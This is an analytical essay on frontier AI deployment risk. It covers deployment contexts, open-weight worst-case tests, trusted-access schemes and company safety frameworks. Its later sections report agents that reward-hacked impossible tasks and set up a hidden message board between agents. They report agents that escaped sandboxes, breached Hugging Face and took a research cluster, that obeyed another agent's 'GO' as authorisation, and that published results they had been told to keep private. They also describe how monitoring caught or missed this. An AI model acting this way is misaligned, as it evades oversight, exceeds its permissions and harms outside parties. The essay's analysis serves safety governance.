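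They therefore want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser warnings and checks on orders for biological materials. They also want people to judge AI by how it shifts the balance between attack and defence in each field. A model that refuses to look for software flaws can't help the people who would repair them, while a determined attacker can train his own model.

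### What counts as context

Some deployment conditions affect how much a model can do. With tools, it can run code or send messages itself instead of telling a person how. Internet access gives it current information and targets it can reach, but also exposes it to text that strangers have written to mislead it. With more autonomy, it does more between human checks. Scale makes rare failures more likely to occur. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks probably won't appear in a trial of a thousand, but will appear about once a week in a product that handles a million tasks a week.

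Other conditions, such as monitoring and the ability to recall or correct a model, affect what the developer can do when something goes wrong. Users may be able to undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), suitable protections may therefore differ between a company that publishes a model's weights and one that offers the model through a programming interface.

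A developer doesn't always decide these conditions alone. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2025 that defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, would also protect against a model with bad aims of its own. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that controls aren't sufficient if the model itself isn't aligned. The incident is compatible with both positions, since either stronger isolation or agents that didn't attack outsiders would have protected Hugging Face.

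### One model in four deployments

A model might be able to write working attacks on common software and know as much virology as a good graduate student. Its developer could offer it in several ways.

When deployed as a chat product, the model only gives advice. A criminal can ask it for attack code, but he has to run the code himself, work out why it failed and come back with the error message. The main threats are that someone tricks the model into giving dangerous instructions, or obtains them through a series of innocent-looking questions. The developer can filter the answers, close the account, and correct the model for everyone at once.

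If the developer turns the same model into an agent with tools, the model can do the criminal's work for him. It can scan a network, try an attack, read the error and try again, so one person can run a hundred attempts at once. An agent can also cause harm without a malicious user. It may follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page, or misunderstand an honest request and delete a company's records. The model's own tendencies also matter more, because fewer people check each step. But the developer can log the agent's actions and require a person's approval for the riskiest ones.

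The developer might next offer a fine-tuning interface. Customers send in examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it. A customer can train away the model's refusals or improve its hacking. Training on ordinary security work can also make a model better at attacks, even if the customer doesn't intend it. The developer still holds the weights, so it can inspect the training examples, filter the copy's output and delete the copy. But it can no longer assume that tests of the original model apply to the copy.

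A developer that publishes the weights gives up these remaining controls. An attacker can retrain the model and connect any tools to it without anyone watching. Security teams can do the same, and can also use the model on systems they would never connect to an outside service.

On this view, a developer could reasonably approve a model for a chat product but refuse to publish its weights, so there is no single threshold at which a model is too dangerous to deploy. The developer approves a model for a particular deployment and has to decide again when the deployment changes.

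### Deployment in company frameworks

In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025), a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, rates harms by their likelihood and severity in the places where its customers work. It considers discrimination likely when a model summarises job applications for a hiring manager. It considers malware unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff do with company tools, although it rates the possible damage as high or very high. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

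One of Cohere's three principles is to focus on risks that people have already observed or can measure. Cohere is sceptical of capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, and complains that the research behind them covers access to information but not the other steps an attacker must complete. Cohere made this argument in February 2025, and the argument is a weaker reason for having no such thresholds now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical for hacking.

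Cohere's standard for launching a model is easy to meet. The company considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. A new model that knew much more biology than the last one would still pass if it refused dangerous questions equally often, even though each failure to refuse would reveal more.

Cohere also lets customers run its models on their own computers, where Cohere has no access to their data or systems. Those customers must do their own monitoring, so Cohere relies on a deployment context it can't observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and put Cohere last with 8%. The grading was severe, however, with Anthropic first at only 34% and a median of 18%.

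Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) combines capability thresholds with attention to deployment. It sets four levels of risk, and models at the top two, high and critical, need further review and protection before deployment. In setting the level, Microsoft may consider not only test results but also the protections around the model, social and institutional factors, and how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. It tests a deployed model again if the risk changes materially, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. Its testers are supposed to allow for the resources of the attackers they have in mind, so they need to put much more effort into testing for a threat from a well-funded group than for one from an amateur.

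Microsoft's lowest level for biological and similar weapons includes models that don't respond to questions about them. After adding protections such as refusals, Microsoft tests the model again to check that its rating is now low or medium. That is reasonable for a model Microsoft runs itself. But if customers can fine-tune the model, they may be able to remove the refusals that gave it the low rating, so a great deal depends on Microsoft actually doing the new assessment.

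Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a significant change in deployment conditions, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, similarly reopens the assessment if the earlier reports no longer apply. OpenAI also matches elicitation to the access users will have, so its framework suggests further training when testing models whose weights will be public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

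Published weights are the extreme case for this view, because the developer can't change the deployment afterwards. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models. Other developers had usually reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. They therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before its release.

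The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it remained about as capable as before.

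For biology, they then trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions to practise on. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, insert mistakes into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player exploits a flaw to recover hidden text.

One of the biology tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model could not help an attacker.

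The other results were more reassuring. The retrained model still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, it did slightly better on one of the team's own biology tests and worse on the others. The two models did about equally well on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

The hacking results barely improved. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools. No version could complete an attack on the larger simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That might be practical for an attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws, but not for one trying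 to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The team also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of them at biology, but without the extra training and the browser, one of the others scored about as well on most tests. The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, since the team didn't retrain the other models.

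According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision.

The results are better treated as a rough estimate than as a true worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biological material in the model's original training data. The team found no clear sign that this had made the model worse at biology, which suggests that an attacker might not gain much by putting the material back, though the team couldn't rule that out. The finding is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to make open models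 safer by leaving material out of the training data, although removing half of some datasets is a mild version of that approach.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that developers had little reason to build the most dangerous system they could, because they might then have to admit that they were releasing something useful to attackers. OpenAI later built such a system and published the results. But those results supported the release, so we can't learn from the study what a company would do with results that weighed against it.

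Wallace and colleagues also warned that comparing new models only with existing open models could lead to risk creep. They expected even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer that finds its retrained model above the threshold has to keep the weights private or show that the world can withstand what the model makes possible.

### When the developer loses control

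Safe deployment conditions offer little reassurance if a thief can steal the weights and run the model without them. A general-purpose model sold to millions of people is also hard to assess in context, because people use it in almost every context. Cohere can describe its customers and what they do, but a company with a popular chatbot serves schoolchildren, chemists and criminals through the same website. It has to prepare for the worst users it is likely to have, so it needs to know what the model could help them do.

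Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important defences don't depend on the developer. An email filter can block a phishing message no matter which model wrote it. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against people using stolen models, foreign models or textbooks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they contrast this kind of societal resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities out of people's hands. They think nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

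Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws at a scale that humans can't match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Other transitions were rougher, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. In the early years of internet attacks, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble this time too for schools, hospitals, power grids and others with weak defences.

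This precedent is less helpful for biology. A software company can send out a correction within days, but a vaccine takes at least months to develop and distribute. However, a biological attacker has to get materials and equipment from somewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these checks. These measures would help whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they have to cover nearly every supplier, because an attacker may need only one that doesn't check.

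Governments would have to do or pay for much of this work, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe governments' record so far as underwhelming. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and argued that it must become central to a broad set of protections, of which alignment is only one. They may well be right about what society should build, but a developer deciding this month whether to publish a model's weights has to judge the risk by the defences that exist now.

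Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. This is a reason for developers to start with deployments they can monitor and withdraw, and to publish a model's weights only once defences against its particular dangers are in place.

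## The view that danger lies in who uses a model

Restricting a model can give defenders more time, but they can use that time much better if they have the model. If it refuses to look for software flaws, it can't help a hospital's security team any more than a criminal gang. People who think the danger lies in who uses a model therefore want the developer to let the hospital use it for this work and keep the gang from doing so.

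The argument is strongest in computer security, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe a strategy they call differential access, which means shaping who gets advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. It gives the makers of widely used software time to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. They need that time because AI currently speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Developers have to test each fix carefully, since a bad one can break the systems it should protect.

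The view also depends on few people having both the intent and the means to cause a catastrophe. For example, it assumes little overlap between the people who want a biological weapon and those who could make one. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds, information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

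But a good enough model supplies part of the means to cause a catastrophe, so the number of people who can cause one could grow even if the number who want to stays the same. Ee and Kraprayoon describe this problem for hospitals, utilities and ports. Many of these have got by with weak security because human attackers were scarce, and cheap automated attacks could end that. The rarity of capable attackers is therefore a good reason to keep checking users rather than refuse everyone or drop the checks.

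### How the assumed attacker moves the threshold

A model can be dangerous in the hands of one attacker and make no difference to another. Suppose one model tutors its user in laboratory work, explaining known methods and working out why an experiment failed. A second model designs new biological agents but gives no help with the laboratory work. The table gives invented probabilities that each attacker obtains a biological weapon within a year.

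| Attacker (all figures invented) | Known weapon, without and with the tutor | Novel weapon, without and with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| Expert | 40% → 44% | 1% → 10% |
| State that already has both weapons | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The tutor makes the novice twenty times as likely to succeed and barely affects the expert. The designer is useless to the novice, who couldn't make what it designs, but it makes the expert ten times as likely to succeed.

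The tutor raises an expert's chance of building a weapon by 4 percentage points and a novice's by 1.9, so the usual focus on novices makes sense only if there are many more of them. With 200 hostile novices and two hostile experts, the tutor adds 3.8 expected weapons among the novices and 0.08 among the experts. The designer adds 0.18, all among the experts. But if a novel weapon would kill fifty times as many people as a known one, the designer is the more dangerous model.

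Companies' thresholds also depend on which attacker they have in mind. The Frontier Model Forum compared six members' biological thresholds in May 2025 and found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers. Microsoft's levels at the time show the effect of the attacker most clearly, because the amount of help rises only a little from level to level and the main change is in who receives it. A model was rated Medium if it gave an expert some help with a known weapon, High if it gave meaningful help to a person with a general science education, and Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person.

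A company's judgment of how dangerous a model is also depends on how much time it assumes the user has and how reliably the user must succeed. Anthropic's test for novices was based on someone with funding and up to a year to spend. A company that assumed a single weekend would find the same model less dangerous. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, which is harder than succeeding once.

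States fit this scheme badly. A government with mature weapons programmes would need an extraordinary model to gain a new kind of weapon, but a more ordinary one can still save it labour. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. The group could perhaps have broken into any one of them by hand. A developer that looks only for things an attacker couldn't do before would miss the advantage of attacking thirty targets at once.

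### Meta's framework, from outcome to response

Meta built its policy around what particular attackers could achieve. In the *Frontier AI Framework* that Meta (2025) published in February of that year, the assessment ran as follows:

1. Meta chose the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. One was the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Its criteria for choosing them were close to the ones OpenAI published two months later, which drew partly on Meta's.
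2. For each outcome, it wrote threat scenarios describing an essential part of the route there. In one, a small cell of such people acquires enough skill to complete complex laboratory work.
3. It listed the abilities a model would need to enable the scenario, such as graduate-level biology and a talent for explaining it to non-experts, and tested for them. If the model fell short, training continued.
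4. If the model had those abilities, Meta tested whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

A model counted as High if it gave significant help without enabling any scenario. Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team, until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. A model counted as Critical if it uniquely enabled a scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then pause development, restrict access to a few experts, and look for further barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe.

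Suppose the cell could now make the weapon but did not know how to spread it. Meta would add spreading it to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the model's rating could drop to High. If there was no such barrier, development would stay paused until Meta had identified adequate safeguards. Adding a scenario is reasonable in principle, because a group that can make a weapon may still be unable to use it successfully. But it also let Meta lower a model's rating by rewriting the framework after seeing the results.

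### Whether High and Critical differ

Soon after publication, a critic objected that High might be an empty category. Meta, like OpenAI, covered only outcomes that nobody could yet achieve at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. Biological attacks are already possible, as the anthrax letters of 2001 showed, so a model mostly makes them cheaper, faster or easier. But any saving allows an attack by somebody who couldn't afford it before, so the model "uniquely enables" the attack at that lower cost. On this reading, every model that gives significant help with such an attack is Critical rather than High.

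The objection fails where a scenario specifies a definite outcome. A model would be High if it enabled the small cell to complete the laboratory work, but the cell might get twice as far with the model and still not complete it. One of the hacking scenarios involved finding and exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. A model that found only easier flaws could help an attacker without meeting that description.

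The critic has a better case against the novel-weapons scenario, in which a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" development. Any significant help seems to complete that scenario, which leaves little room for a High rating. Meta also conceded that it had no definitive numerical measure of uplift and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

The word "uniquely" creates the opposite problem, because a rival's model can lower the rating of Meta's. Read literally, the definition would keep two equally capable models below Critical, however dangerous they were, because an attacker could use either.

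### The 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls the new version more rigorous. In several respects it is. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means only that it would be a material factor. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could do the same, or if deploying it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting. The two levels now differ largely in when the danger begins. A High model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it, whereas a Critical one may do harm earlier, for example through theft or internal use. This deals with most of the critic's objection.

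Meta also stopped counting general-purpose AI among the existing tools when it decides whether an outcome is new, so an outcome that a rival's model already makes possible can still count as new. (In its definition of an uplift study, the comparison group still has existing AI models.) It also changed the target in its main hacking scenario from a fully patched organisation with state-of-the-art security in 2025 to one with security typical of its kind in 2026. A model that could break into an ordinary hospital but not a well-defended bank might therefore cross only the new threshold.

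Meta's tests also assume a skilled adversary who can only send prompts if the product is closed, and someone who can retrain the model if the weights are published. In hacking, a model is rated Moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that reaches 75% in any category is treated as High, and Meta won't deploy it until harder tests determine its rating.

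The new labels for Meta's responses exaggerate how much the policy changed. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", but the old policy also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk. One passage on Critical models is now stricter, because Meta must have implemented and validated the safeguards, not just identified them. But the table of thresholds lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

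Much therefore depends on the evidence Meta requires of itself. Its illustrative standard for biology is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of tricks to get round its refusals. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may require more when the model or the deployment is riskier. It should, because a novice with a few tricks copied from the internet is the sort of attacker its first biological scenario describes.

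Meta can assign the Critical level because the risk can't be reduced in the planned deployment, but it then permits deployment once the risk has come down. These rules seem to conflict, and the obvious way to satisfy both is to plan a different deployment. For models with strong hacking abilities, Meta says it will consider arrangements that favour defenders, such as major software companies and widely used open-source projects.

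### Trusted access as a safeguard

Trusted access means giving vetted users abilities that the public doesn't get. OpenAI treats it as one of three possible bases for arguing that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a dangerous model. A developer can argue that the model reliably refuses to help malicious users, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people who get access won't use the model in a way that creates the risk.

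The argument from trusted access is about the people using the model, so no test of the model can establish it. The developer needs evidence about who the users are, what they want the model for, whether someone else could take over their accounts, and whether the developer would notice if they broke the rules. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, shows how a company can try to gather this evidence.

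Individuals must prove their identity through a government ID check and other "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and it considers whether they could strengthen security more widely.

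OpenAI then divides access into tiers. The standard tier keeps the usual refusals. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and research into new flaws. It covers more capable models and adds specialised hacking models, the newest of which needs separate approval. The reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on, and users can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. These restrictions limit how many people have the most dangerous abilities and reduce the damage from a mistaken approval at a lower tier.

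Approved users also give up some privacy. Daybreak approval doesn't by default include zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards a customer's data immediately after processing. A security team has good reason to want this option, since its requests may describe flaws it hasn't yet fixed, and a thief could use a stored copy. But without records, OpenAI would find it harder to spot a trusted user slowly preparing an attack. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports on a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to let OpenAI monitor for risky activity while still supporting zero retention.

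Identity checks work best against novices with known weapons, who will struggle to pass as security professionals or virologists. They work least well against experts with novel weapons, because an expert's credentials are real. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, and he would presumably have passed any check of his credentials. A state can also set up a convincing company or recruit someone who already works at a real one. Against experts, the developer has to rely more on narrow permissions and on monitoring what people do once they have access.

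### Who gets left out

Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and so far the companies have mostly done so. In 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations would get its model Mythos and which would have to wait. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, an essay named after that programme, objects that Anthropic had no agreed criteria for these choices and no accountability for them. A simple rule such as choosing "credible defenders" wouldn't settle much, because people may disagree about which defenders should come first. An American company may think first of firms whose systems American consumers depend on, while people in a smaller country may think first of their own government's cybersecurity agency.

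Large firms have an advantage under almost any such scheme, because they have security staff, lawyers and often an existing relationship with the developer. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red at all. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access, the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, and a bank can bear that risk more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases concentrate control over AI in a few companies and government agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

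Supporters of trusted access can answer that organisations can benefit from the model without having access to it. When a software company uses the model to repair a flaw, every customer who installs the repair is safer. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that one way to set priorities is to start with cloud and security providers that already serve many others. Serving many others is a better reason to favour large firms than their size or wealth. The restriction can also be temporary. Even the Stimson Center accepts that restricting access may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

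The benefits won't reach everyone automatically. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often have old systems and too few security staff, so they may be slow to install fixes and unable to use a powerful model even if a developer offered them one. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for suitable tools and for engineers to help install them. They cite an American programme spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and fix security flaws in hospital systems. Without this help, giving the best-defended companies a head start could lead attackers to concentrate on everyone else.

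The complaint about who chooses is harder to answer. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, which rules out the crudest kind of favouritism but doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but criticises the lack of accountability over who sets them, by what published criteria, and what an excluded person can do about it. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* proposes moving the decision to an outside body. That would help only if the body were accountable too, since a government could use its control over access to reward friends and punish critics.

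Without waiting for such a body, a developer could publish its main criteria, give reasons when it refuses someone, reserve places for hospitals and open-source projects, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. Publishing very detailed criteria would help impostors write convincing applications, but the developer could share those in confidence with an independent panel that hears appeals.

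## The view that danger lies in how the model itself behaves

Even perfect vetting of users doesn't make a model safe if the model breaks into somebody's computer during an ordinary task because that seems the quickest way to get a good result. People who worry about this want developers to judge a model by how it tends to behave as well as by its abilities.

The worry is a model that has both the ability and the tendency to cause harm. A bad habit that is only a nuisance in a weak model, which fails at most of what it tries, can become a serious threat in a more capable successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls this kind of danger loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers a model that evades its developer's controls, or that acts by itself in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft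 if a person did it.

A model can develop such tendencies without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it rewards, so a model that earns them by cheating learns to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a well-known example from about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That did no harm, but an agent with hacking skills and a network connection can cheat in ways that damage other people's systems.

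This danger starts in training, when the model is already doing tasks and using tools, though no customers have access to it. The developer also knows least about the model's behavior at this stage.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence for this view comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure their full capabilities.

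The trouble had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident, and the agent kept looking for a way to do it. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board for agents that were mostly supposed to work alone. Some of them also found ways onto the internet.

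OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the security team revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs that happened to wipe the board. The leaders of the response didn't realise how important the board had been, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

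By the next day the agents had a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator, giving hundreds of assignments to others.

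Most of the agents involved had tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. METR inferred that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it agrees that the supposed check kept many of them going. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

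Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that had checked just a few runs might therefore have seen only good behaviour.

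Between 11 and 13 July the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring alerted the company on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

METR's numbers are more certain than its account of the agents' motive, which rests on what the agents wrote while they worked. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, which excluded the earlier training, and could redact confidential information. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its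 drafting and redaction decisions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and suspended research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

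It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The most useful change may be a time limit for investigating the most severe alerts. In June, the on-call staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

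OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident in detail and knew what behaviour to look for.

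The company also changed its training to reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Other exercises teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. These changes address the tendency itself, whereas isolation and monitoring only limit the damage it can do.

### Blaming the set-up

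Sceptics attribute the incident more to how OpenAI ran its tests than to the models. The blogger Philipp Dubach describes the attacker as an agent system, whose tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring shaped what the models could do. OpenAI had switched off protections, set impossible tasks, given supposedly separate agents access to the same service, and left its best monitors off. Individually, these look like ordinary engineering mistakes.

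OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly ordinary when it isn't. The complaint has merit, because the set-up explains how the agents got out but not why they tried so hard. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly cheated by probing their surroundings during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this. Unlike a badly configured network, a habit learned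 in training stays with the model wherever the developer runs it. A sceptic can still fairly call the habit a configuration mistake, since better training tasks might have prevented it.

The hundredfold drop is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in ten attacks infrastructure without the production set-up and one in a thousand does so with it. A company that runs 20,000 agents should still expect 20 of them to attack. This calculation also assumes that each agent acts alone. In July one agent's board drew in more than a thousand others, so a low average rate would have been a poor guide to the damage.

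OpenAI had another escape after tightening its controls. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network configuration. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The sceptics can cite this case too, since a correct configuration would have prevented it. But it also suggests that even a company on high alert will make such mistakes, and that a model that keeps looking for them will find some.

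A model's propensity to escape matters even though the sceptics are probably right that a better set-up would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A model that rarely tries to escape can be run safely behind much weaker barriers than one that tries constantly.

### Measuring what a model tends to do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this kind of behaviour in a simulation. Models in the tests carried out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or a service to reach the people who rely on it. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3%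 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous hacking, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would do the same thing. Astra was more dangerous than Sol in this test, but it may not have been more inclined to attack, because the test counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. The results would look much the same if both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, with Astra nearly always succeeding and Sol succeeding in a fifth of its attempts.

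A simulation may also miss how a model behaves with access to the real internet. OpenAI has described a separate AISI evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services. In one, it was trying to find a way into the simulated network where its target was, and it used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

Some of a model's tendencies appear only when it is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that none of the tests before deployment had caught. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in one case the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published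 them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

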